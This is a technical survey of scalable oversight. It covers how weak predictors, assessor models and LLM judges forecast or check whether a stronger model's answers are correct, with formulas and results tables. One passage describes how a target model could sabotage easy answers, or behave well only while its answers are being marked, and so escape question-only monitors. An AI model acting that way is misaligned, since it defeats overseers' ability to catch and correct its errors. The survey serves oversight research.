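The forecasts held up across different settings for generating the target's answers, proportions of right and wrong answers, and ways of combining the small model's activations into one embedding. They were weaker on tests that require more reasoning, such as SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from many fields. They also transferred poorly from one dataset to another.

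These results support a more modest conclusion than the project's first reports drew. *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), presented at NeurIPS conference workshops, stated that smaller models could predict a frontier model's correctness "with high accuracy". The 2026 paper recommends the probes as "lightweight in-distribution confidence estimators", meaning for questions like those in their training data.

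### Why a larger predictor may not be better

Zhu and colleagues found that performance depended less on the predictor's size than on how well the small model's embeddings fit the target's pattern of right and wrong answers. A simple probe can use only the distinctions that are easy to extract from an embedding. Logistic regression, for example, needs a single direction in the embedding space that broadly separates the questions the target answers correctly from those it gets wrong.

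Suppose a target model fails mostly on questions about obscure people. A small model's embeddings might clearly separate famous names from obscure ones, while a larger model's embeddings mainly separate history from chemistry. A probe on the small model would then predict the target's failures better, even if the larger model could answer more of the questions. If the target failed mostly on chemistry, a probe on the larger model would predict better.

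In the crossed test by Xiao and colleagues, where predictors saw only the question, whether a predictor knew the answer also mattered little. This is encouraging for oversight, because a supervisor may not need a larger predictor each time the target grows. However, a small model's size and benchmark scores don't show how well it will predict a particular target's success. The supervisor has to try several predictors on marked answers from that target, and may have to choose again when the developer releases a new version with different weaknesses.

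### Assessor models

Researchers were training outside predictors on AI systems' test results before Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to small language models. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, called such a predictor an assessor model and wrote it as

$$\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$$

An assessor estimates the probability of a result $r$ when a system with description $\pi$ attempts a problem $\mu$. One proposal is that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. The probe described above is an assessor for a single system, and it uses the small model's embedding as the description of the problem.

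An even simpler early assessor, described in *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022), predicted whether GPT-3 and a family of Google models would correctly reformat data such as dates, names and phone numbers. The assessor was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. It received simple facts about the prompt, such as whether a piece of text contained digits, and facts about the model, such as its size.

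For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, the assessor's AUROC was 0.917. The probability GPT-3 assigned to its own answer had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.944, but getting that probability requires running GPT-3. One forecast from the assessor takes about 1,450 simple comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues then rejected every prompt to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed about 5,340 prompts, or 21.7% of the GPT-3 test set. GPT-3 had failed on 5,114 of them, which was 46% of all its failures, and succeeded on 226. Rejecting these prompts therefore saved a lot of computation and lost few correct answers. But the assessor was overconfident about failure, since GPT-3 had succeeded on about 4% of the rejected prompts.

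The task probably made prediction easier than usual. The GPT-3 prompts contained zero to ten worked examples, and the largest model's accuracy rose from 56% with one example to almost 90% with ten. An assessor could therefore do well partly by counting the examples in the prompt. This cue would not help a supervisor whose questions all have the same format.

Results on harder and more varied questions were much weaker. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) collected the results of 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It combined four ways of turning a question into numbers (embeddings) with three kinds of classifier, which gave 12 assessors for each model and 492 model-assessor pairs. In most pairs, the assessor predicted only slightly better or worse than chance, and the best pair had an AUROC near 0.7. No embedding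 was consistently the best. Small language models fine-tuned as assessors did not match the simpler ones.

To measure practical value, Pacchiardi and colleagues calculated the share of questions that a system could accept while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. This share dropped sharply when they lowered the limit from 20% to 10%, and it was near zero for every pair of model and assessor at limits stricter than 5%. The best model was right only 75% of the time, so a strict limit required the assessor to find nearly all of the model's errors. The shares were even lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that the assessors had not trained on.

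Human judgement is not an obvious replacement. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's predictions of whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly were only slightly better than guessing.

### Difficulty, wording and unfamiliar questions

Question-only predictors may transfer poorly because they learn patterns that hold only in their training data. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared an outside assessor with a probe on the target's own activations, for six open-weight target models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The assessor received embeddings (numerical representations of text) from a commercial OpenAI model. The probe used activations from the end of the question, before the target had written anything.

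The probe needs only two averages. If $\mu_{\text{true}}$ is the average activation for questions the target answers correctly and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ is the average for the rest, the score for a new activation $h$ is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{\text{false}})$$

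The score measures how far the activation lies towards the "correct" side. Because the score is not a probability, the researchers tested only how well it ranks questions. Both predictors were trained only on TriviaQA. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over the six targets.

| Test | Outside assessor | Probe on the target |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
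| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the outside assessor did better than the probe on the target for five of the six targets, all but the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. On other factual questions and simple arithmetic, the probe transferred much better. An outside supervisor may therefore lose little on familiar questions but a good deal on unfamiliar ones.

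Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the target's activations contain a signal about its own ability that is absent from the question's text. But their comparison doesn't show that only the target has this signal, because they didn't test a probe on another language model, whose activations might contain information that a general text embedding lacks. Work by Ashuach and colleagues suggests that such a probe would have done better than the assessor, although they found that a model's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions.

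Neither predictor was much use on GSM8K after training on trivia, but success on maths problems can be predictable. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests whether probes on the activations of two Qwen2.5 maths models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, can predict whether the most common of five sampled answers will be right. It compares the probes with a baseline that uses only the words in the question and gives rarer words more weight.

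| Test and predictor | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, probe on activations | 0.838 | 0.845 |
| MATH, words in the question | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| GSM8K, probe on activations | 0.717 | 0.784 |
| GSM8K, words in the question | 0.582 | 0.568 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, predictions based only on the question's words achieved more than three quarters of the probe's improvement over chance. Even question length alone gave an AUROC of about 0.7. Much of what the probe detected on MATH could therefore be difficulty that is apparent from the wording. MATH covers many topics and levels, so certain words may indicate a hard problem. GSM8K problems are more alike, which probably explains why their wording was less informative.

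The same explanation may apply to SuperGPQA. When nearly all the questions are hard, a predictor has to recognise which of them the target can solve, rather than just separate easy questions from hard ones. Whether the target can solve a hard question may depend on reasoning steps that the question doesn't reveal. Oversight would often involve such questions.

### The need for marked answers

A probe can't learn a target model's weaknesses without a record of the target's right and wrong answers, so the supervisor has to run each new target on suitable questions and mark the results. Once trained, the probe can score any number of similar questions without repeated samples from the target.

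The record of marked answers may not need to be large. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results with 160 marked TriviaQA answers, and training on 2,560 matched training on more than 48,000. They trained their probes on the target model's own activations, so a probe on another model's embeddings may need more.

*100 instances is all you need* (2024) also reduces the work for each new model. It trains a general assessor on the records of earlier models, then tests the new model on a small set of reference questions. The assessor uses those results to adapt its forecasts to the new model. This worked about as well as training a separate assessor on the new model's full record when the kinds of question were familiar, but every method did worse on unfamiliar kinds.

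A supervisor can also skip the training and use another model's confidence directly. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, did this for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available. They used confidence scores from other, often weaker, models. These scores ranked GPT-4's answers better than its own stated confidence did on nine of twelve question-answering datasets, and combining the two gave the best results on all twelve.

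This works when the same questions are hard for both models, but it fails when both are confident and wrong. A supervisor without marked answers would have no direct way to notice that failure. A trained probe has the same problem on tasks that nobody can mark reliably.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Even a perfect question-only forecast gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same probability of being correct. This matters more when the target model is less consistent. The table shows the best possible scores for three imaginary targets when the predictor knows the exact chance of success on every question.

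| Target's chance of success | Highest AUROC | Lowest Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% on half the questions, 50% on the rest | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 99% on half the questions, 1% on the rest | 0.99 | 0.01 |

For the first target, no amount of training data would raise the AUROC above chance. For the last target, the question is almost enough to predict success, because the target nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on any given question. A question-only predictor can therefore score low either because it is a poor predictor or because the target's answers to the same question vary.

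This limit does not show up in some experiments. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the target always chose its most probable next token and gave only one answer to each question. A probe that scores well under those conditions may do worse when the target's answers vary between attempts.

### Errors on easy questions

A question-only predictor is least useful when the target makes a rare mistake on a question it would normally get right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues give an example in which Mistral 7B wrote that A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882. The question had one of the highest scores among those the model got wrong. Milne is famous, so the question looked easy, and a score based only on the question could not reflect the wrong digit in the answer.

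Even rare errors on easy questions can add up. Suppose a target answers 10,000 easy questions with 99% accuracy and 1,000 hard ones with 50% accuracy. It makes about 100 errors on the easy questions and 500 on the hard ones. A supervisor who checks the 1,000 answers with the lowest forecasts will find all the errors on the hard questions but miss the 100 or so on the easy ones.

The same applies if the target model deliberately gives a bad answer. If it sabotaged its answers to ten of the easy questions, the forecasts would stay at 99%, and the supervisor in this example would check none of them. The probe could learn to expect sabotage only if the target had done the same on similar questions while the supervisor was collecting marked answers. A target that behaved well then and badly later would keep its high forecasts.

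Pacchiardi and colleagues don't allow assessors in their benchmark to use the target model's output, partly because this makes the assessors harder for the target to manipulate. The target can't raise its score with a persuasive explanation if the assessor never reads it. But the assessor then can't find mistakes in the explanation either, so catching a bad answer to an easy question requires a judge that examines what the target wrote.

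## Which errors a weaker model catches in a stronger model's answers

A judge that reads the target's answer can notice a mistake it could not have predicted from the question alone, such as one wrong digit in a famous author's birth year. In scalable oversight, the judge would usually be the weaker of the two models. It helps only if it rejects a good share of the target's wrong answers and accepts most of the right ones. Both shares depend on the target and the questions as well as on the judge.

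### Acceptance and detection

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $V$ be 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The acceptance rate on correct answers and the detection rate on wrong answers are

$$\text{acceptance} = P(V=1 \mid c=1), \qquad \text{detection} = P(V=0 \mid c=0)$$

Papers usually call them the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

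A useless judge can score well on either rate alone. For example, a judge that rejects nine in ten answers at random detects 90% of the errors but accepts only 10% of the correct answers. For any judge that ignores what the answer says, the two rates add up to 1, so their average, called balanced accuracy, is 0.5. An overseer also needs to know each rate separately, because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Missed errors remain among answers that nobody will check again, while wrongly rejected answers waste an expert's time.

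Neither rate depends on how many of the target's answers are wrong, so an overseer could measure both on a test set with many errors, then rely on them for a target that rarely makes any. This works only if the target's errors are as easy to spot as those in the test set.

### Fifteen models judging one another

They often are not, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found when they had 15 instruction-tuned models judge answers from all 15. Fourteen of the models have open weights and 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other is GPT-4o. The questions comprised 2,347 maths problems, from grade school to olympiad level, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 reasoning questions in ordinary language. The test had three steps:

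1. Each model answered every question 64 times.
2. The researchers marked the answers and picked eight from each set of 64, with four right and four wrong where possible.
3. Each judge read a question and one answer, without the answer key, wrote out its reasoning and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

These judges were not trained on a target model's graded answers, unlike the general predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models' records. A supervisor who just asked one chat model to check another would get a similar judge.

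Judges from every model family tested accepted correct answers more often on easier questions. The researchers measured difficulty by how often a varied set of models got the question right. How often the judges caught wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

The judges' written reasoning suggests that this happens because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags then match. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. According to an automated check, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers to hard problems contained a mistake of this kind.

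A simplified judge that only compares answers makes the pattern easier to see. Let $y$ be the right answer, $t$ the target's answer and $j$ the answer the judge reaches by itself. If the judge accepts only when $j = t$, then

$$\text{acceptance} = P(j = y \mid t = y), \qquad \text{detection} = 1 - P(j = t \mid t \neq y)$$

On harder questions, the judge accepts correct answers less often because it is less likely to find the right answer itself. It doesn't necessarily detect wrong answers less often, because it also rejects a wrong answer when its own answer is wrong in a different way. An overseer therefore can't assume that a judge with a high detection rate on hard questions understood the errors.

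This can even make a judge worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge never picks the right one. It then rejects every correct answer. When the target is wrong, the judge picks the other wrong option half the time, so it detects 50% of errors. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25. With ten options, it would detect 89% of errors and have a balanced accuracy of 0.44. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 0.5 on the hardest language-reasoning questions, many of which have three or four options, but not on maths or knowledge questions.

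### Errors from stronger targets

The most important result for oversight is that detection of wrong answers fell substantially as the target models became stronger. Acceptance of correct answers was mostly above 70% for all targets and approached 100% for the strongest. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only questions that every model had got wrong at least once.

When judging maths answers, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is the stronger model at maths, despite having fewer parameters than Qwen2.5-72B. On one group of hard problems, it succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for Qwen2.5-72B. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy in judging that model would be only 0.585.

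Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kind of mistake stronger models make. In a problem about adding two randomly chosen primes, Llama 3.1 8B first said that 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum, then counted that case among the even sums. It concluded that the sum is always even, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer. A judge can catch this contradiction without solving the problem. Stronger models more often overlook a case early and reason consistently from there, so their solutions look sound. An automated analysis of wrong answers from all 15 models supports this. The stronger the model, the less often its wrong answers contained a contradiction or a basic error in arithmetic or fact, or lacked a final answer.

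Two other causes may have made the decline look steeper. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share errors, although detection also fell for nearly all the other judges. Some answer keys may also be wrong, in which case a judge that rightly accepts a correct answer is counted as missing an error. Questions with wrong keys are especially likely to remain in a set that every model got wrong at least once. Vendrow and colleagues found many faulty questions in benchmarks, so this effect could be considerable.

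The decline fits the 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that smaller models' answers are easier for judges of every size to classify. They measured this with AUROC, which doesn't depend on the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, so a greater tendency to accept larger models' answers doesn't fully explain why they are harder to classify. Larger judges also did better than smaller ones, so a small judge assessing a larger model's answers has both disadvantages.

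### How much the judge's ability helps

A supervisor might respond by using a stronger judge. Over all questions, judges that solved more problems themselves also had higher balanced accuracy, in a nearly linear relationship. When Zhou and colleagues separated the questions by difficulty, the benefit turned out to be uneven:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Effect of a judge's own ability on balanced accuracy |
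|---|---|
| 10% to 30% (hard) | On maths, early gains that level off at about 0.65; little or no gain elsewhere |
| 40% to 50% (medium) | Steady gains, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80% to 90% (easy) | Steady gains until the judge solves about 90% of the problems itself, then steeper ones |

On maths problems with a 20% to 30% success rate, Qwen3-32B was clearly better at solving them than Qwen2.5-72B, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracies as judges differed by about 0.1. Knowing the right answer should be enough to reject a wrong one, so some judges must have accepted a convincing solution without properly comparing it with the answer they could have worked out themselves.

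A judge's benchmark score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will supervise. The researchers chose better judges for half of the questions by measuring each judge's balanced accuracy on the other half. To do this, a supervisor would need marked answers from the target model. Estimating which questions are hard doesn't require marked answers. When the researchers estimated difficulty from how much eight answers from a small model disagreed, they found the same main trends.

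Stronger judges also lose much of their advantage when the target is strong. The researchers compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as judges by measuring how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers each judge accepted. The difference between the judges narrowed for the strongest targets because neither caught many errors, and accuracy rose by at most about 10 percentage points with either. On language reasoning, both judges detected fewer than half of the strongest target's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B detected more than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it accepted more correct answers.

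This gives limited support to using small models as supervisors. When the target is strong, a small judge may do almost as well as a large one, but only because the large one also does badly. The judges were most useful with weak and medium targets. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and by 2.5 points afterwards.

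On those 181 problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens to judge an answer from Qwen3-4B and 482 to solve a problem itself. Judging took less computation than solving, but still far more than reading off a single probability.

### Judges that reason at length

Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in a mode that lets them reason at length before giving a verdict. Like the ordinary judges, these judges accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, but they also got better at detecting errors as problems got easier. We would expect this from a judge that makes better use of its own solution, and it addresses the weakness that some ordinary judges showed on easy problems.

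Detection still fell as the targets became stronger, but on the paper's heat maps it ended around the middle of the colour scale instead of near the bottom. Longer reasoning therefore probably reduces the decline without removing it. The decline also appeared with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and with two other prompts for Qwen2.5-72B, one of which told the model to solve the problem first.

The main targets did not use the extended reasoning mode, and the strongest commercial model in the study was GPT-4o. Current frontier models reason at length and make fewer mistakes on such problems. If the trend continues, their remaining errors will be even harder for an ordinary judge to detect, but the study doesn't measure this.

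### Shared errors

A judge is least likely to reject a wrong answer when it would have given the same answer itself. How often this happens can't be determined from the judge's accuracy. The table compares two pairs of hypothetical models on 100 questions with four options each. Every model gets 80 questions right, and the judge accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own.

| | Independent models | Similar models |
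|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 74 |
| Only one right | 32 | 12 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 6 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7 | 8 |
| Acceptance on correct answers | 80% | 92.5% |
| Detection on wrong answers | 93% | 70% |

A judge similar to the model it checks accepts more answers because the two models share the same knowledge, but it also misses more errors because they make the same mistakes. A supervisor who compared judges only by acceptance rate would prefer the similar one, even though it misses more than four times as many errors.

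Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this similarity called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. An earlier measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different answers. CAPA compares the answers themselves and takes account of how much probability each model gives to every option. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$, their observed agreement over a set of questions $D$ is

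$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\,\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its probabilities.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and independent models spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, then

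$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

and

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes. The similar pair in the table gives the same answer to 80 of the 100 questions. The expected agreement rate for independent models is $0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653$. If each model puts all its probability on the option it chooses, the pair's CAPA is therefore $(0.8 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653)$, or about 0.42.

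To test whether judges favour similar models, the researchers had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without the answer key. They measured the judges' similarity to 39 models separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

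Across all nine judges, the share of answers a judge accepted correlated strongly with its similarity to the target model, at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to 0.60–0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35–0.45 for larger ones, but remained statistically significant. The bias was therefore strongest in the small judges, which would be the cheapest to use for oversight.

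The share of accepted answers combines the two rates, so these correlations don't show how much of the bias comes from accepting wrong answers. A judge that compares answers with its own would favour a similar model even without preferring that model's style.

Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of popular frontier models become more similar as the models become more capable. This is worrying for a supervisor who relies on one leading model to catch another's errors. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so the trend isn't just a result of the models giving more correct answers. But the adjustment assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly across the wrong options, and real questions often have one especially tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer keys could also contribute, because capable models that all give the true answer would appear to share a mistake.

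A much weaker judge can be a poor check on a target model, even though it should be less similar to the target. Suppose the target gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, while the judge gets 40 wrong, including 9 of those 10. If the judge gives the same wrong answer as the target on 4 of the 9, comparing answers will detect 60% of the target's errors. But the judge will also reject 31 of the target's 90 correct answers, because it gets those questions wrong itself. Its differences from the target come mostly from ignorance, so a judge that knows things the target doesn't would be more useful to a supervisor.

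The same kind of difference helps when a weak model trains a strong one. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers and often outperforms it. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of small models on 15 datasets. The strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weak models' 79.2%. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models were less similar, and the correlation between similarity and gain ranged from −0.69 to −0.94 across the pairs.

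### A model's own errors

A judge is most similar to the target when both are the same model. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested whether models are especially likely to accept their own wrong answers. They used six open-weight vision-language models, which take both images and text, and five sets of questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

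A lenient judge would accept many wrong answers from any model, so the researchers also had all six models judge one another's errors. They collected 20,394 wrong answers and obtained 122,364 verdicts. The prompt didn't reveal which model had written an answer, so the effect differs from the overconfidence that arises when a prompt presents an answer as the model's own. Leaving out terms for individual questions, their statistical model for judge $j$ and target $t$ is

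$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = a_j + b_t + d + s_j\,[\,j = t\,]$$

Here $a_j$ accounts for the judge's general leniency, $b_t$ for how convincing the target's errors are, and $d$ for the dataset. The last term applies only when the judge and target are the same model, which multiplies the odds of acceptance by the odds ratio $e^{s_j}$.

All six odds ratios were well above 1. Jin and colleagues also tested whether the models prefer their own answers in general, using a smaller set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

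| Judge | Odds ratio, own errors (95% interval) | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 36.0 | 10.0 |
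| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 13.0 | 14.0 |

If a judge accepted 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean that it accepted about 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean about 93%.

On average, the models' preference for their own answers was 17.6 points when those answers were wrong and 10.5 when they were correct. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), so general self-preference doesn't explain the whole effect. But it may explain more than half, and two of the six models preferred their own correct answers more strongly than their wrong ones. A judge that simply reaches the same answer again would show both preferences.

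When these models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated that error or were compatible with it. In a stricter re-marking, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Asking the same model to try again is therefore a poor way to find its errors, at least on questions like these.

Jin and colleagues got better results from a narrower check called MirageCheck. The model answers the question again, and if the two answers conflict, it writes a question about the visual detail that would decide between them. A fresh copy answers that question from the image without seeing either answer, and another step matches its observation to one of the two answers. Based on the published averages, detection of wrong answers rose from about 27% to 60%, while acceptance of correct answers fell from about 84% to 62%. Balanced accuracy improved by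 only about 6 percentage points, so a supervisor who looked only at detection would greatly overestimate the gain.

Medical images may be an unusually hard case, since false acceptance in a sample comparison was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on them than on general images. All six models are small, so the study doesn't test how well a weak judge evaluates a much stronger target. Its main lesson for oversight is that the judge should be a different model from the target.

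### How surprised a second model is

If shared errors are the problem, a judge with different training should be a better check. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), who found judging across model families particularly effective. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, also argue for model diversity, using a method that requires neither graded answers nor a written verdict.

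The judge reads the question and the target's answer once. The score, called cross-model perplexity, measures how unlikely the judge finds the words of that answer. For an answer with $T$ tokens $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$, it is

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_v(\hat y_i \mid x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p_v$ is the judge's probability for each token. If the answer is a single letter and the judge gives it a probability of 0.5, the score is 2. At a probability of 0.01 it is 100, which suggests an error. On multiple-choice questions, the score therefore ranks answers by the judge's own probability for the chosen option, so it works like a graded version of comparing answers.

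Gorbett and Jana used seven instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. Across 15 pairs on MMLU, the second model's score distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.727. The entropy of the target's own token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, had an AUROC of 0.595. A second model is most useful when the target is confidently wrong, because the target's low uncertainty doesn't reveal the error.

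The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, at 0.623 against 0.584. On TriviaQA, the target's own entropy did better, at 0.779 against 0.750 without a source passage in the prompt and 0.732 against 0.656 with one. The score also penalises a correct answer if the judge would have worded it differently.

Gorbett and Jana conclude that on tasks like MMLU, the judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it judges, and that it is enough for the two models to be different. They rely mainly on pairs of models from different families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

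| Target (accuracy) | Judge (accuracy) | AUROC, judge's surprise | AUROC, target's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (56%) | Qwen2.5-7B (72%) | 0.896 | 0.503 |
| OLMo 7B (56%) | Llama 3 8B (62%) | 0.822 | 0.503 |
| Mistral 7B (56%) | Llama 3 8B (62%) | 0.753 | 0.720 |
| Mistral 7B (56%) | Qwen2.5-7B (72%) | 0.711 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3 8B (62%) | Qwen2.5-7B (72%) | 0.694 | 0.652 |
| Mistral 7B (56%) | OLMo 7B (56%) | 0.584 | 0.720 |

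The table supports a weaker conclusion. The judge's surprise averages 0.743 over the six pairs, against 0.636 for the target's entropy, but the whole advantage comes from OLMo, whose entropy was no better than chance. Over the other four targets' rows, surprise averages 0.686 and entropy 0.703. Models of the same size also differ in ability, and in five of the six pairs the judge was noticeably more accurate than the target. In the remaining pair, the two were equally accurate, and the judge's surprise did much worse than the target's entropy. Another MMLU pair with nearly equal accuracy, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 1B, also showed no benefit, with scores of 0.580 and 0.588.

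A judge from the same model family sometimes did better than one from a different family. For answers from Llama 1B, the larger Llama model had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.786 for Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen2.5-7B was the more accurate of the two judges. Diversity may still matter, but these pairs don't separate its effect from that of the judge's knowledge.

A simpler method, checking whether the judge's own answer matched the target's, did at least as well as the surprise score when the judge was at least 5 percentage points more accurate than the target. Its AUROC was 0.756 on MMLU and 0.898 on GSM8K, compared with 0.749 and 0.623 for the surprise score on the same pairs. However, the judge has to write a full solution to every maths problem, which takes far more compute than reading one. Asking these judges directly whether the answer was correct worked poorly, with an AUROC of 0.518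 on MMLU.

The study provides little evidence about weak judges of strong models. Whenever the two models differed in size, the larger one was the judge, and no judge was less accurate than its target. A weaker judge would also assign low probability to many correct answers because it lacked the target's knowledge, so the score would not distinguish that knowledge from error. Shrivastava and colleagues' work on GPT-4 comes closer to testing a weaker judge. It shows that a weaker model's confidence can add information, but it compares that confidence with GPT-4's stated confidence, which is a poor signal, and it doesn't report the share of GPT-4's errors that the weaker models would have caught.

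## Using correctness predictions to accept, reject or escalate answers

A judge that catches only some errors can still save work if its scores show a supervisor which answers to check. The usual plan relies on escalation, which means sending doubtful answers to a slower, costlier and more reliable check, such as a human expert. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Checking every answer reliably costs too much.
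2. A weak predictor's score carries information about whether an answer is right.
3. A system can therefore accept answers with high scores and escalate the doubtful ones.
4. Experts then spend their limited time where the errors are.

Expert checks are expensive, so a supervisor can accept answers with high correctness scores and send the rest to experts. The scores are informative when the questions resemble ones with marked answers, and the general predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained let a system answer more questions at the same error rate. But the supervisor has to decide how high a score must be for an answer to be accepted unread, and experts will see the errors only if those errors get low scores. This approach therefore helps least with errors that the judge and the target share, because the judge may give those answers high scores. It also assumes that the expert's verdict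 is right.

### Where to set the thresholds

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out the best way to use such a score. In their model, a system sees only a weak judge's score $w$, between 0 and 1, and then accepts the answer, rejects it or asks for a strong check. Let a strong check cost 1, and let $a$ be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and $b$ the cost of rejecting a right one. If the score is calibrated, an answer with score $w$ is wrong with probability $1-w$, so the expected costs are

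$$\text{accept: } a(1-w), \qquad \text{reject: } bw, \qquad \text{check: } 1$$

The best policy picks the cheapest action for each answer. Accepting is cheaper than checking when $w$ is above $1 - 1/a$, and rejecting is cheaper than checking when $w$ is below $1/b$. This gives the two-threshold policy:

$$\text{reject if } w < \frac{1}{b}, \qquad \text{check if } \frac{1}{b} \le w \le 1-\frac{1}{a}, \qquad \text{accept if } w > 1-\frac{1}{a}$$

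If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one are each ten times as bad as having to check an answer, the system accepts answers whose predicted probability of being correct is above 0.9, rejects those below 0.1 and escalates the rest. If each mistake is less than twice as bad as a check, escalating is never worthwhile.

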